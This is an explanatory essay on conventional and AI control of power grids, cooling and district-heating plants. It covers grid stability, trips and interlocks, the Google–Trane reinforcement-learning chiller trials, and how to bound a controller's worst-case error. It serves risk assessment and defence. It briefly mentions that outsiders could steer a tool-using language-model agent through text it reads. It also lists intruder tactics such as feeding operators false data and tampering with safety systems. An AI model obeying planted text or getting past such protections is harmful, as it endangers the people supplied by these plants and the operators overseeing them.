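# AI control of power grids, cooling and heating: how it can fail and how foreign intruders threaten it

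## How electricity, heating and cooling are controlled

Power grids, cooling plants and district-heating networks (which pipe hot water from a central plant to a town's buildings) run under automatic control. Small computers read sensors and adjust generators, pumps, valves and switches, some of them many times a second, while a few people in a control room watch and step in when needed. Most of these computers use conventional automation, meaning they follow formulas and thresholds that engineers wrote and can read. Some plant owners now give part of the work to an AI controller, which makes decisions using a model learned from data.

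The AI controller may choose badly, or an intruder, possibly working for a foreign state, may get into the control system and issue commands. The intruder does not need AI to do this, and most recorded failures and attacks involved conventional automation. The harm in either case depends on how quickly the plant leaves its safe range and which devices are in place to stop it.

### Why supply and demand must match every second

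A grid's wires store almost no electricity, so at every moment generators must supply what customers use plus what the lines lose as heat. Batteries and pumped-storage reservoirs can store energy, but in this balance they count as customers while charging and as generators while discharging.

When a power station drops out, customers go on drawing the same power, and the missing energy comes from the motion of the heavy rotors in the remaining turbines and generators, which turn in step across the whole network. The rotors slow down, and the frequency of the alternating current falls with their speed, from a normal 60 hertz (cycles per second) in North America or 50 in Europe. Too much generation speeds the rotors up and raises the frequency. NERC's *Balancing and Frequency Control Reference Document* (2021), a primer from the organisation that sets reliability standards for North American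 grids, compares this to a water tank that pumps fill and customers drain, with the water level representing the frequency.

Under the European Commission's *Commission Regulation (EU) 2017/1485* (2017), the EU's rulebook for running transmission grids, the standard frequency range for continental Europe is 50 millihertz (0.1%) either side of 50 hertz. After the largest sudden loss the grid is designed to withstand, the frequency may briefly deviate by up to 800 millihertz, but it has to settle within 200 millihertz and should return to normal within 15 minutes. The long blades of steam turbines can vibrate and crack if the frequency goes far outside these limits. Generators therefore disconnect automatically when it strays too far, and each disconnection deepens the power shortage.

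Unlike frequency, which is practically the same across a network, voltage, the electrical pressure that drives current through a line, varies from place to place. It depends heavily on reactive power, the part of the power in an alternating current that moves back and forth between generators, lines and motors without doing any net work. Too little reactive power in a region makes voltage sag and motors stall, while too much, as can happen around long, lightly loaded lines, raises voltage until it endangers insulation and electronics. Reactive power is hard to send over long distances, so each region has to supply or absorb its own. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *August 14th Blackout*, the official inquiry into the North American blackout of 2003, lists balancing reactive power among seven key concepts of reliability, directly after balancing generation and demand. On the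 highest-voltage lines in most of Europe, voltage is allowed to range from 90 to 105 per cent of the nominal value.

A controller must manage voltage as well as frequency to keep a grid running. Mainland Spain and Portugal lost all power on 28 April 2025 because of voltage problems. *28 April 2025 Blackout*, by ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, attributes the collapse to oscillations, gaps in the control of voltage and reactive power, and generators that cut their output or disconnected. Voltage rose fast, and more generators disconnected. No AI controller was among the causes. *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* (2026), a commentary from the UK Energy Research Centre, rejects some commentators' claim that the cause was a shortage of inertia, the energy stored in spinning rotors.

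### The layers that respond

The fastest layer of control is protection, which consists of independent devices that disconnect equipment when current, voltage or frequency leaves safe limits. If lightning strikes a line, the current jumps, and a protective relay in the substation opens a circuit breaker, usually within about a tenth of a second. The generators can stay in step only if the fault is short, and the European Commission calls the longest fault the grid can withstand the critical fault clearing time. According to the *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023), a manual on industrial control from the US standards agency NIST, such devices usually carry local programming and can act without instructions from the control centre. Protection is meant to save equipment and may do so at the expense of the supply, since a generator that trips leaves the others with more load.

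Losing a large generator, which NERC treats as an everyday event, sets off a slower sequence. The times below are NERC's, except those in the row on protection.

| Layer | When it acts | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Protection | Milliseconds | Disconnects a faulty line or machine |
| Inertia | 0–12 seconds | Rotors release stored energy and slow the fall in frequency |
| Generator governors | 10–60 seconds | Admit more steam, gas or water to the turbines |
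| Automatic generation control | 1–10 minutes | Sends new output orders to selected generators |
| Operators and reserves | 10 minutes to hours | Bring in reserve plant and prepare for the next loss |

Inertia comes from a generator's spinning rotor and needs no command. Solar farms and batteries connect through power electronics and have no such rotor, although their software can imitate one to some degree. A governor is a device on the generator that measures its speed and adjusts the turbine, much as cruise control does in a car. It begins to respond almost at once, without a message from elsewhere. It adjusts output in proportion to the frequency error, a rule called droop. With the typical droop of 5 per cent, a 5 per cent fall in frequency (3 hertz in North America) would raise output by the generator's whole capacity, so a dip of 0.1 hertz raises it by about a thirtieth of capacity.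 If the frequency keeps falling, relays cut off blocks of customers at preset frequencies to keep the rest supplied.

Governors stop the fall but leave the frequency low, because a proportional rule needs some remaining error to keep pushing. Automatic generation control, a program in the control centre, brings it back. It depends on SCADA (supervisory control and data acquisition), the system through which operators see and command distant equipment, and which typically collects readings every two to six seconds. From these the program computes the area control error, the number of megawatts by which one region is out of balance:

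ACE = (actual net export − scheduled net export) − 10B × (actual frequency − scheduled frequency)

B is the region's frequency bias, a negative number that states how many megawatts the region is expected to contribute to the shared grid for each 0.1 hertz of error. The full formula also has a small correction for metering. In NERC's example, a region with a bias of −50 has bought 300 megawatts but is drawing 310, and the frequency is 60.01 hertz. The first term is −10 and the second is +5, so the total is −5 and the region should generate 5 megawatts more, even though frequency is slightly high. A governor responds to the speed of its own shaft, but this calculation depends on meters at the region's borders and on the links that carry their readings. Wrong readings could make generators raise output when they should lower it, or the reverse.

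Human operators supervise the programs. *High Value Opportunities to Advance Automation in Electric Grid Control Rooms* (Cassiadoro, Kincic and colleagues, 2021), a study for the US Department of Energy, describes the tools they use. A state estimator calculates load and generation at every point of the network and fills in for failed meters. A contingency analysis uses those results to compute what would happen if a given component failed next. Alarms report changes, and in a major disturbance they can arrive by the hundreds or thousands. Operators must also be able to perform some emergency tasks so rare that they may never come up in a whole career. According to the study, a tool is acceptable in a control room only if operators can take manual control when it malfunctions.

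Human operators are the slowest layer. According to the trade publication Digital Substation, the Iberian cascade lasted about 90 seconds, hardly enough time to read the alarms. The outcome of such an event depends on the automatic layers and on how much margin the operators had left beforehand.

Under the N-1 rule, the grid must survive the loss of any single major component. If two parallel lines can each carry 1,000 megawatts, operators may not load them with 1,600 between them, because if one failed, the other would have to carry it all. A European Commission regulation uses this rule to define the states of a grid. In the normal state, the grid is within its limits and would remain so after any failure on a prepared list, with the help of available remedies. In the alert state, the grid is still within its limits, but at least one listed failure would push it beyond them despite those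 remedies. In the emergency state, the grid has already exceeded a limit. The regulation calls several simultaneous failures with a common cause an exceptional contingency. Simultaneous failures at twenty power stations would qualify if identical software made the same mistake at all of them, or if an intruder with access to all twenty caused the failures.

### Cooling and heating plants

A cooling plant has the same kinds of parts as a power grid, but its controls work more slowly. In NIST's description of a control loop, a sensor measures something, a controller compares the reading with a setpoint (the target value), and an actuator such as a valve, breaker or motor changes the process. Loops can be nested, with one loop's measurement determining another's setpoint. The controller near the machinery is often a programmable logic controller (PLC), a small industrial computer that reads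 sensors and drives pumps, valves, breakers or motors.

A chiller plant cools a building such as a hospital, an office tower or a data centre. Its chillers are large refrigerating machines that draw heat out of a loop of water. Pumps send the cold water, often at about 7 °C, to coils, and fans blow air over them. A second loop carries the heat to cooling towers on the roof. The plant has setpoints for the temperature of the water leaving the chiller, the pressure difference that the pumps maintain, and the temperature of the water returning from the towers. A building management system chooses these setpoints and how many chillers run, and also controls the air in the rooms. If a room is too warm, the system signals a box in the duct to let through more air. Most of these decisions concern comfort and the electricity bill, and their effects take minutes or hours to appear.

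Interlocks are stricter and block an action until some condition holds. For instance, a chiller may not start until a switch in the pipe detects flowing water, because without flow the water in the machine could freeze and burst the tubes. Cut-outs stop the compressor when refrigerant pressure climbs too high or oil pressure drops too low. After such a stop, a large chiller commonly needs several minutes to restart, and a full data hall keeps heating up in the meantime.

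District heating applies the same scheme to a town. Boilers or a combined heat and power (CHP) plant, which also generates electricity, heat water that pumps push through buried pipes. In each building, a heat exchanger transfers the heat to the radiators and a valve regulates the flow. The main setpoint is the temperature of the water leaving the plant, which operators usually raise as the weather gets colder. The pumps are controlled to maintain a set pressure difference at the building that is hardest to supply, because if that building gets enough flow, the others will too. Pressure must also stay high enough everywhere to keep the hottest water from boiling in the pipes, and valves must not close too fast, because stopping the moving water suddenly can burst a main. Relief valves and boiler cut-outs guard against extreme pressures and temperatures.

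Hot water may take hours to reach the edge of a large network, and the walls of buildings hold heat for hours more. A wrong supply temperature set in the morning may not affect anyone until the evening. This delay gives operators time that grid operators don't have, but it also hides the mistake. Pressure, however, changes in seconds. Heating and cooling plants both need electricity for their pumps, so a long power cut also causes heating or cooling to fail wherever there is no backup supply.

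### Setpoints and trips

An operator, an optimising program or an AI controller may change a setpoint at any time. A protective trip is a fixed limit in a separate device that stops the machine or opens the breaker whatever the setpoint is. For example, a chiller might have a setpoint of 7 °C and a low-temperature trip at 3 °C. If someone enters 0 °C by mistake, the trip should stop the chiller before its tubes are damaged. A stopped chiller is a serious problem in a heatwave, but the owner can start it again.

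This only works while the trip is separate from the controller. For dangerous processes, NIST describes a safety instrumented system, which has its own sensors, logic and actuators and brings the plant to a safe state when a reading crosses a preset threshold. Engineers used to build these systems with no connection to the ordinary controls. Some modern designs let the two communicate, or put both into one device from one supplier. This is convenient, but it may give a fault or an intruder a path from one to the other. Anyone evaluating a controller should ask early whether it can access the trip settings.

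### Office computers and plant computers

PLCs, SCADA, relays and building management systems are all operational technology (OT), the computers and devices that monitor and move physical equipment. Information technology (IT) handles an organisation's data. The main concerns in IT are leaked or altered data, and a reboot is an acceptable fix for many problems. In OT, according to NIST's comparison, human safety comes first and the process second, a reboot may be unacceptable, and a security patch may have to wait for an outage that the owner plans days or weeks ahead. OT components often last 10 to 15 years or longer, compared with three to five for office computers, and some run on operating systems that their makers no longer support.

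Isolation used to give OT some protection, because OT ran on its own hardware and protocols. Owners have since connected it to office networks and remote maintenance for business reasons, and NIST judges that this has made it significantly less isolated. An AI controller that uses weather forecasts, electricity prices or a cloud service will usually need more of these connections.

### A controller that errs and a controller under an intruder's command

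A bad command to a pump may do the same physical damage whether a model chose it, a tired operator typed it or an intruder sent it. NIST includes both hostile governments and human error in one list of threats to OT. The source of the command still matters a great deal to defenders.

A controller that errs does so where its rules or training were weak. The sensors still give correct readings, operators can see that something is off, and the trips still work. An intruder intends harm and can time it for the coldest night. The incidents NIST warns of include false information sent to operators to disguise a change, altered alarm thresholds, and interference with protection and safety systems. An intruder may also strike several plants in the same minute, which the N-1 rule protects against least. A limit that is adequate against error may therefore fail against attack, so a defender has to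 test it for both.

If an intruder feeds false temperatures to an AI controller and the controller responds correctly to them, the incident is easily mistaken for a model failure, even though the model is sound. Securing the sensors would help much more than retraining the model.

### What counts as a catastrophe

Authorities have not agreed on what counts as a large blackout. *Power Outage/ or Blackout*, a hazard profile from the UN Office for Disaster Risk Reduction (UNDRR), finds that official definitions of size are generally lacking. The National Governors Association (2024) reports that each US state sets its own definition of a prolonged and widespread outage, and that the usual criteria include a duration of several weeks. *Surviving a Catastrophic Power Outage* (2018), from NIAC, the US government's advisory council on infrastructure, defines a catastrophic outage as one in which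 physical damage keeps power off for weeks to months, across several states or regions, for tens of millions of people.

For someone deciding what a controller may touch, that bar is too high, since no owner would accept much smaller disasters either. From here on an event is catastrophic if it meets any one of these conditions:

- it cuts power to a whole region or country, or cuts it for longer than about 72 hours, the mark that UNDRR quotes from the US Department of Homeland Security for a long-term interruption;
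- it endangers lives through cold or heat;
- it destroys equipment that takes months to replace, such as a large transformer.

The Iberian blackout qualifies by its extent alone, since it hit a population of nearly 60 million. Digital Substation reports that power was back after 12 hours in Portugal and 16 in Spain, while UKERC gives around 17 hours for the last customers. The blackout would fall well short of NIAC's definition. A heating failure in a single town in January can also qualify, even if the town still has electricity.

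## What changes when a learned model replaces fixed rules

Whether a learned model could help cause an event on that scale depends first on what the plant's owner lets it do. A model that predicts tomorrow's demand may have the same design as one that opens circuit breakers, but a wrong forecast affects machinery only if several people and programs fail to catch it. Anyone assessing such a system should begin by listing every output the model has, the range allowed for each, the people who can overrule it, and what takes over when it stops.

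### A ladder of authority

| Rung | What the model does | Example | What acts on the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Forecasting | Predicts a quantity | Charge left in a grid's batteries two hours from now | Operators and existing programs, which plan around it |
| 2. Advising | Proposes an action | Suggests which customers to disconnect in an emergency | An operator, who carries it out or declines |
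| 3. Choosing setpoints within limits | Sends target values to lower-level controllers | Sets a chiller's water temperature between 4.4 and 11.1 °C | The existing control loops, with trips behind them |
| 4. Acting directly on equipment | Switches or moves machinery | Starts a pump or opens a breaker | The machine itself, unless an interlock blocks the command |
| 5. Acting through a language-model agent with tools | Reads text and data, plans steps and runs other programs | Reads alarms, runs a grid study and issues switching orders | Whatever its tools can reach |

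Models on the two lowest rungs are not strictly AI controllers, because a person or another program still makes the decision, but in practice they can end up controlling equipment. If a forecast goes into the program that dispatches generators without human review, a wrong forecast changes what the generators do. Advice also becomes control in effect when operators routinely accept it and have only a minute to consider each suggestion. New York's audit of how its utilities use AI, listed in Utility Dive's *AI in the Power Sector*, cites a risk in "growing dependency". An assessor should ask how often a person has stopped a wrong output.

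The fifth rung is the agent, a language model connected to programs that it can run. A language model learns from large amounts of text to produce more text. Agents are on the top rung because their powers are the hardest to specify, although an agent whose tools only read data can do less damage than a small fourth-rung controller that switches pumps. A setpoint controller returns a fixed list of numbers, and an engineer can set a range for each. An agent can combine its tools in ways nobody listed, so the limits have to be built into the tools. It also reads text such as emails and maintenance notes, and an outsider who can write some of that text may be able to steer it.

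*Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025), a review by ERCOT, which runs the grid for about 90 per cent of Texas's demand, lists other weaknesses of language models: they were trained on little power-engineering data, lack safety guardrails and are not adapted to physical principles. ERCOT concludes that they hold promise as supporting tools under expert oversight, which would put them on the second rung.

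### The Google and Trane cooling trials

Some of the best-documented AI controllers run cooling plants. Google began applying machine learning to the cooling of its data centres in 2016, with staff carrying out the system's recommendations. By 2018 a learned controller was adjusting the cooling directly. Google and its AI laboratory DeepMind then worked with Trane, a supplier of building management systems, to try a similar method in other people's buildings. This was harder because demand in an ordinary building changes with the number of people inside, while demand in a Google data centre is fairly steady.

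*Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes live trials at a university chiller plant that cooled several buildings and at a building with a shopping centre, restaurants, flats and a clinic. Cooling at both sites already followed a sequence of operations, the trade's term for written rules for which machines run and at what setpoints.

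The AI controller used reinforcement learning, in which a model learns to choose actions by trial and reward. Its reward was the plant's electricity use with the sign reversed, so lower consumption scored higher. Every five minutes it took in 50 readings, such as temperatures, flow rates and which machines were on, and it had about a minute to answer with 12 values. At one site, these values were:

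- the temperature of the water leaving each of three chillers;
- the temperature for the cooling towers, the flow through the condenser pumps (which serve the loop that runs to the towers) and the pressure difference in the chilled-water loop;
- how many chillers, towers and pumps of each type should run;
- two settings for free cooling, in which cold weather does the work and the compressors stay off.

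Most of these are setpoints and belong on the third rung. Deciding how many pumps run is closer to the fourth, although the building management system checked every command for safety and could change it before passing it on.

The controller chose its settings in three steps. It first generated up to about 100,000 combinations that obeyed 59 constraints on actions. The constraints were inequalities that an engineer could read, such as a maximum chiller setpoint. The program applied them to every candidate, so the model could not break them.

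Ten neural networks, trained on the same records but from different random starting points, then predicted what each combination would do over the next 15 minutes. They predicted the electricity use and 24 measured quantities that had to stay within limits, known as observation constraints. The program added one standard deviation of the ten predictions to their average as a safety margin and discarded any combination that crossed a limit. For example, the water in the main supply pipe might have an upper limit of 45 °F (7.2 °C). If the networks predict 44.5 °F on average with a standard deviation of 0.3 °F, the total is 44.8 °F and the program keeps the combination. If the standard deviation is 0.8 °F, the total is 45.3 °F and the program discards it.

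The program usually chose the remaining combination with the lowest predicted electricity use, again with a penalty for disagreement among the networks. In 5 per cent of decisions it tried a promising but uncertain option to collect new data.

The observation constraints hold only if the model's predictions are right, and Luo and colleagues state that they could not guarantee the constraints would be met. In one trial, the AI controller met them about as often as the rule-based controller did, and both sometimes broke limits that turned out to be too tight.

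Written rules, rather than the model, made the important decision of how many chillers to run. Starting or stopping a chiller has effects that last for hours, and the chillers were to switch no more than once every two hours to protect the machines, but the model predicted only 15 minutes ahead. The system also did not control the order in which the chillers took turns, which changes only every few weeks.

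By default the sequence of operations ran the plant, and the AI controller took over only after an operator flipped a switch. Control went back automatically if the controller broke a constraint by more than a tolerated amount or produced no action. A missing action could result from a bug or from conflicting constraints that left no options, and such conflicts did occur. The developers and Trane, the building-system provider, could each end AI control by hand if a recommendation made them uneasy. After that, Trane had to flip the switch again before the AI could resume.

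To measure the savings, the team alternated daily between the AI controller and the written rules for three months at each site. They excluded the two hours after every handover and compared only hours with similar weather and demand. The AI controller used about 9 per cent less energy at one site and 13 per cent less at the other. The engineers had tuned the written rules before the trials, so an average plant might save more. But the companies that built the system also measured its savings, and they ran the trials between seasons. The savings shrank when the weather was hot and demand was high, probably because the controller has fewer choices when machines run near full capacity. The trials therefore provide little evidence about savings during heatwaves.

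### Written rules and learned policies compared

Conventional automation comes in several forms. The simplest is a threshold: start the second chiller when the water rises above 8 °C and stop it below 6 °C. Most loops that hold a setpoint use PID control, short for proportional-integral-derivative, which computes its output from the error e, the gap between the setpoint and the reading:

output = K₁ × e + K₂ × (sum of e over time) + K₃ × (rate of change of e)

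Engineers choose the three constants, and the loop then reacts to the present error, the accumulated error and how the error is changing. A more elaborate method, optimisation on a physical model, usually takes the form of model predictive control. A program uses equations for the plant to find the best sequence of actions over the next few hours, carries out the first, and then solves the problem again.

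An engineer can understand a threshold rule from one line and a PID loop from its three constants. A large optimisation is harder to follow by hand, but its equations and limits are written down. The learned part of the Trane controller consists of ten networks with layers of 128 units each, and nobody can tell by reading them why it chose a certain tower temperature. But the 59 action constraints around the networks are readable, so an owner can know which commands the controller will never give, even without knowing why it gives the ones it does. ERCOT describes tools that help explain single predictions, such as LIME, which fits a simple formula to the model's behaviour near one case. That formula may reassure an operator about today's decision, but it does not describe what the model would do in a storm next year.

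Conditions new to the plant are a harder test. A fixed threshold works the same way at 45 °C outside as at 25 °C, so it is predictable, though it may be wrong. A physical model carries over to new conditions as far as its equations hold. A learned model relies only on patterns in its data, and those can mislead even in ordinary weather. Luo and colleagues found that a model trained on records from the old rule-based control often ignored the control actions completely. The old rules had kept many settings constant, so the model could predict energy use well from the weather and demand alone. It could not predict the effect of changing a setting, which a controller must be able to do. The team fixed this by selecting inputs carefully and training only on data from the AI controller's own operation, although they had about ten times as much data from the old rules.

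The ten networks tend to disagree where data are scarce, so the spread among them gives some warning. But they all learned from the same records and may all make the same mistake. Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, adds that reinforcement learning can settle on a poor policy without any sign of it.

Fixed rules also fail in cases nobody foresaw. During the Iberian blackout, generators with conventional controls disconnected while voltage was rising, which made things worse. A PID loop can fail less visibly. If a valve is fully open and the water is still too warm, the accumulated error keeps growing, and when demand drops the loop holds the valve open far too long. Engineers call this fault windup and usually add a rule against it, but somebody has to think of adding it. ERCOT reports that its rule-based check for price errors in the electricity market is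 slow and error-prone, and that some errors could go unnoticed for more than six months.

Optimisation on a physical model is often worth trying before a learned policy. In Rawat's simulations, exact methods generally match or beat reinforcement learning wherever a computer can solve the problem exactly. DeepMind did not take this approach because of the cost of building, checking and maintaining a detailed model of every building.

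A written rule stays the same until somebody edits it, and reviewers can check the edit line by line. The Trane controller retrained every day on all the data collected so far, so a test passed on Monday covered only Monday's model. Tests of such a controller therefore have to be repeated before each new version goes live. Changes to conventional software can cause a similar problem. During the trials, engineers several times changed the ordinary program that turned the AI's answers into commands, so the same answer could then have a different effect on the plant.

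A PID loop may need only one sensor, whereas the Trane controller needed 50 readings and a history of clean data. The team found sensors that were stuck, jumped suddenly or gave physically impossible values, and some readings were in different units from the limits they were compared with. Drift was a subtler problem. At one point the sensors inside the chillers read 2 °F higher than the sensor on the main supply pipe, where the limit was 45 °F. The model learned to ask the chillers for 47 °F, which brought the water in the main pipe to 45 °F by that pipe's own sensor. The written rules didn't make this correction. But if a technician had then recalibrated the chillers' sensors, the same request could have sent 47 °F water down the pipe until the model adjusted.

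ERCOT also points out that data no one considered sensitive may need protection and backup once critical decisions depend on them.

When conventional automation fails, an engineer can usually feed it the same readings again and watch it repeat the mistake. A learned controller may not repeat the mistake, because it may have retrained since or may have been exploring at the time. With a decision every five minutes and a 5 per cent exploration rate, the Trane controller would explore about 14 times a day. A learned controller's mistakes may also look reasonable. Every setpoint can be within its permitted range while the combination is wrong for that day, so an alarm on any single value would not go off.

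### What grid operators use today

On the grid, learned models mostly operate at the lowest level of autonomy. ERCOT uses two forecasting tools, one for the charge left in its network's batteries and one for large customers that can change their consumption quickly. Both forecast two hours ahead in five-minute steps, as well as a day and a week ahead, and update hourly. Each forecast averages seven conventional machine-learning models, and ERCOT adds a separate neural network for some extreme weather. People see the results in a web tool for analysing trends. A program for finding the causes of price errors was still in development in August 2025.

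ERCOT's other ideas are still proposals, with preliminary ratings of cost and benefit. They include tracing the origin of oscillations and speeding up the calculation of a cheap and secure output for every generator. That calculation now takes so long that operators have to limit what they study in real time. The review also lists frequency control, voltage control and restoration after a blackout as possible uses of reinforcement learning in the industry, but reports no such system at ERCOT. It attributes slow adoption partly to models that are hard to explain. Other obstacles are incomplete and scattered data, staff with little training in machine learning, and security standards that make cloud computing awkward to use.

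PJM, which runs the grid in all or part of 13 eastern states and Washington, DC, has reached a similar view. *Insights from PJM Interconnection's Exploration of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), which describes PJM's own experiments, concludes that AI's potential is enormous but "will not be fully realized overnight".

Reports from 2026 show more activity at the same levels. Wilden (2026), in *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI*, found that utilities use AI to forecast demand and to decide which equipment to maintain first, but that outputs that are uneven and can't be audited are limiting wider use. Santee Cooper, South Carolina's state-owned power company, has a partnership with Google for AI-driven forecasting. ERCOT is also working with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology on machine learning for connecting new plants and customers to the grid, according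 to Walton (2026), in *Machine Learning Curves*. An error in this planning work could lead to a badly placed connection, but engineers have time to find it before construction begins.

Research on learned models is moving towards use in grid control rooms. POWER Magazine's *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden* reports on grid projects among 278 research awards that the US Department of Energy announced in July 2026. Hendrik Hamann of Brookhaven National Laboratory, whose teams train models on voltages, power flows and frequency, says that operators study only a handful of the billions of situations that could arise. He claims that a learned model can do some studies up to a thousand times faster than the usual physics-based programs. If that holds up, it would be sensible to have the learned model pick out the worrying cases and the slower program check them. However, nobody would then check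 the dangerous cases that the model had wrongly passed as safe.

Another award went to EPRI, the American power industry's research institute, for an "agentic" system for local distribution grids. Pacific Northwest National Laboratory is working with Amazon's cloud business on tools that would help operators during wildfires, hurricanes and attacks. AZoM's *PNNL Utilizes Neuro-Symbolic AI to Manage Rapid Data Center Loads* describes tests in the laboratory's control centre. The tools combine learned models with explicit knowledge of physics, because language models on their own sometimes produce made-up answers. The laboratory wants the tools to support human oversight.

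None of these projects currently lets a learned model control a large grid's generators or breakers. Learned models have more control over cooling because the stakes are lower, the plant reacts more slowly and it can always return to the old rules. There is little evidence from heating. Luo and colleagues found that most studies of reinforcement learning for heating and cooling stop at simulation. One of the exceptions they name controlled the hot-water tanks and heat pumps of 20 houses, a much smaller system than a city's heating network.

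### The record of outages

No public inquiry into a power cut or a heating or cooling failure appears to have named a learned controller as a cause. This is somewhat reassuring, but it would be much stronger evidence of safety if learned controllers had been running large plants for decades.

The Trane trials were too short to show that serious failures are rare. The AI controlled cooling at two sites on alternate days for three months, about 90 days of AI control in total, and Luo and colleagues report no loss of cooling. If the chance of a serious failure on any day is p, and the days are independent, the chance of seeing none in 90 days is (1 − p)⁹⁰, which is still 5 per cent when p is about 0.033. So the trials cannot rule out, at the usual 95 per cent confidence, a failure rate of about one a month. Ruling out anything worse than one failure in ten years by the same method would take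 about 30 years of operation without a failure. Thirty plants could provide that in a year, but only if their failures were independent, and plants that share the same software may fail together.

An inquiry might also miss a model's part in a failure. If a learned forecast underestimates demand on a winter evening, and operators therefore keep too few power stations ready and some customers lose supply, the inquiry may well blame a shortage of generation. To trace the outage to the forecast, investigators would need a record of the model's inputs and outputs, which one expert told Wilden most utilities could not reconstruct. Failures in private cooling plants are even harder for outsiders to learn about, because the owner of an office building whose chillers stop for an hour has little reason to publish the cause.

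Conventional automation runs nearly everything and has had nearly all the opportunities to fail, so its long list of failures does not show that learned models are safer. A fair comparison would need the number of failures per year of operation for controllers with the same level of control in similar plants. Nobody seems to have published such figures. To collect them, an owner would have to log the readings, the output and the model version for every decision, and keep the log where the controller cannot alter it.

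## Working out the worst an error could do to a power grid

Without failure rates, an assessor can't say how often a learned controller will make a serious mistake. Working out how bad the mistake could be is easier, because a controller can't move more power than its outputs control. Engineers already judge some rare events by their impact alone. Bell (2026), in *Review of NESO's frequency containment provisions*, a study for Britain's energy regulator, defines risk as the probability of a disturbance multiplied by its impact, but makes an exception for events with such a large impact that they deserve action whatever their probability. A controller's worst error belongs in that group until someone shows that its impact would be small.

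### What the controller can move at once

To work out the worst error, the assessor starts with the list of the controller's outputs. For each piece of equipment that the controller commands, directly or through another program that accepts its setpoints, the assessor records the largest change in megawatts the equipment could make within a few seconds from the worst starting point. Shortages and surpluses go in separate columns because the grid holds different reserves against them. The figures below are for an invented controller.

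| Equipment | Largest sudden shortage | Largest sudden surplus |
|---|---|---|
| 400 MW of batteries | 800 MW (full discharge to full charge) | 800 MW (full charge to full discharge) |
| 300 MW gas turbine | 300 MW (stops at full output) | 0 (needs minutes to start) |
| 100,000 heat pumps of 3 kW | 300 MW (all start) | 300 MW (all stop) |
| Breaker feeding a 100 MW factory | 100 MW (closes) | 100 MW (opens) |
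| Total | 1,500 MW | 1,200 MW |

Each battery's power rating counts twice in the total because the battery can switch from charging at full power to discharging at full power, which is easy to miss when adding up advertised capacities. The controller's past behaviour is a poor guide to the worst case, since a model that has never moved more than 50 MW in a day may still have permission to move 1,500 MW. A limit in a separate device can reduce the total, but a limit inside the model's own program shouldn't, because the bug that produces the bad command might also disable it.

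The next step is to compare the total with the largest sudden loss the grid operator already holds reserves to cover. If the total is smaller, the error uses up reserve and costs money but shouldn't cut anyone off, provided nothing else goes wrong at the same time. If it is larger, a controller error has become the largest single loss the operator must cover, and either the operator buys more reserve or the owner puts less equipment under the controller.

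I would keep the total loss an error could cause well below the reserve, because an error may coincide with other faults. A learned model is most likely to err in weather it has rarely seen, and according to Bell, faults on an overhead line can be 1,000 or even 10,000 times as frequent in bad weather as in normal weather. The total includes knock-on losses. Some small generators have relays that disconnect them when the frequency changes too quickly, and NESO, which operates Britain's grid, adds their output to the loss it plans for.

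### From megawatts to hertz

The energy in the spinning rotors varies with the square of their speed, so a 1 per cent fall in speed releases about 2 per cent of it. This gives the initial rate at which frequency falls after a sudden loss:

rate of fall = ΔP × f₀ / (2 × E)

When a grid suddenly loses power, its frequency starts to fall at a rate of ΔP × f₀ / (2E), where ΔP is the missing power, f₀ is the normal frequency, and E is the energy stored in all the spinning machines. If a 50 Hz grid with 150 gigawatt-seconds of stored energy loses 1.5 GW, the rate is 1.5 × 50 / (2 × 150), or 0.25 Hz per second, and the frequency reaches 49 Hz in about four seconds if nothing responds. As a check, losing 1.5 GW for four seconds leaves a shortfall of 6 gigawatt-seconds, and slowing the rotors from 50 to 49 Hz releases about 4 per cent of their stored energy, or about 6 gigawatt-seconds.

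The same loss does more harm on a grid with less stored energy. Britain's operator had been paying to keep at least 120 gigawatt-seconds, and in 2025 it proposed lowering the minimum to 102 to save an estimated £96 million a year. Bell broadly agreed that this need not raise the risk unduly, but found the supporting evidence too unclear to give the industry full confidence. Britain's relays begin disconnecting customers when the frequency falls to 48.8 Hz.

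| Stored energy | Initial fall after losing 1.5 GW | Time to 49 Hz | Time to 48.8 Hz |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 GW·s | 0.25 Hz per second | 4.0 s | 4.8 s |
| 120 GW·s | 0.31 Hz per second | 3.2 s | 3.8 s |
| 102 GW·s | 0.37 Hz per second | 2.7 s | 3.3 s |

These times assume no response, but real grids do respond. Bell points out that any store of energy can do the job of the rotors if it is large enough and the grid can draw on it quickly enough, and Britain already uses batteries for this. A reserve of the right size can still be too slow. Suppose reserves start immediately and rise steadily until, after T seconds, they replace all of the missing 1.5 GW. On the 150 GW·s grid, the frequency then falls by 0.25 × T / 2 Hz. If the reserves take one second, it falls by about 0.13 Hz. If they take ten, it falls by 1.25 Hz to 48.75 Hz, low enough for Britain's relays to start cutting people off.

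The formula treats the grid as one machine with one frequency, so it doesn't show where the power goes. Three hundred megawatts of heat pumps starting in one city might overload that city's transformers while barely changing the national frequency. The formula also leaves out voltage. An assessor therefore needs a separate study of local lines and another column in the inventory for reactive power.

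### Many small devices under one program

A single 3 kW heat pump is too small to concern a grid operator or a regulator, but 500,000 of them draw 1.5 GW. If one program starts them all at once, the grid has the same shortage as if a very large power station had failed. Stopping them all at once causes a similar surplus. The inventory should therefore list the program as a single 1.5 GW unit.

Switching on 500,000 heat pumps that draw 3 kW each adds at most 1.5 GW of demand. If 200,000 are already running when the command arrives, the other 300,000 add only 0.9 GW. A long "off" command on a cold night can bring the increase closer to 1.5 GW, because most of the houses are cold by the end of it and their thermostats switch the heat pumps on at the same time.

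The danger comes from common-cause failure, in which supposedly separate parts fail together for the same reason. If two plants have controllers that each fail on one day in a thousand, and the failures are independent, both fail on the same day about once in a million days, or roughly 2,700 years. If both plants install the same faulty update, both fail on the day it arrives. An assessor should therefore add up megawatts by software version, supplier and data source as well as by owner, because two otherwise unconnected companies might make the same wrong move if they buy the same price forecast.

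Bell lists demand that switches in response to a common price signal among correlated events. He understands that the effect already shows up in records of Britain's grid frequency, though it is not yet large enough to need much extra reserve. He says every event in the last 20 years that made Britain's relays disconnect customers involved correlated outages. On 9 August 2019, for instance, one network fault led two generating units to disconnect when they should have stayed on. According to UKERC, this left more than a million customers without power for nearly an hour.

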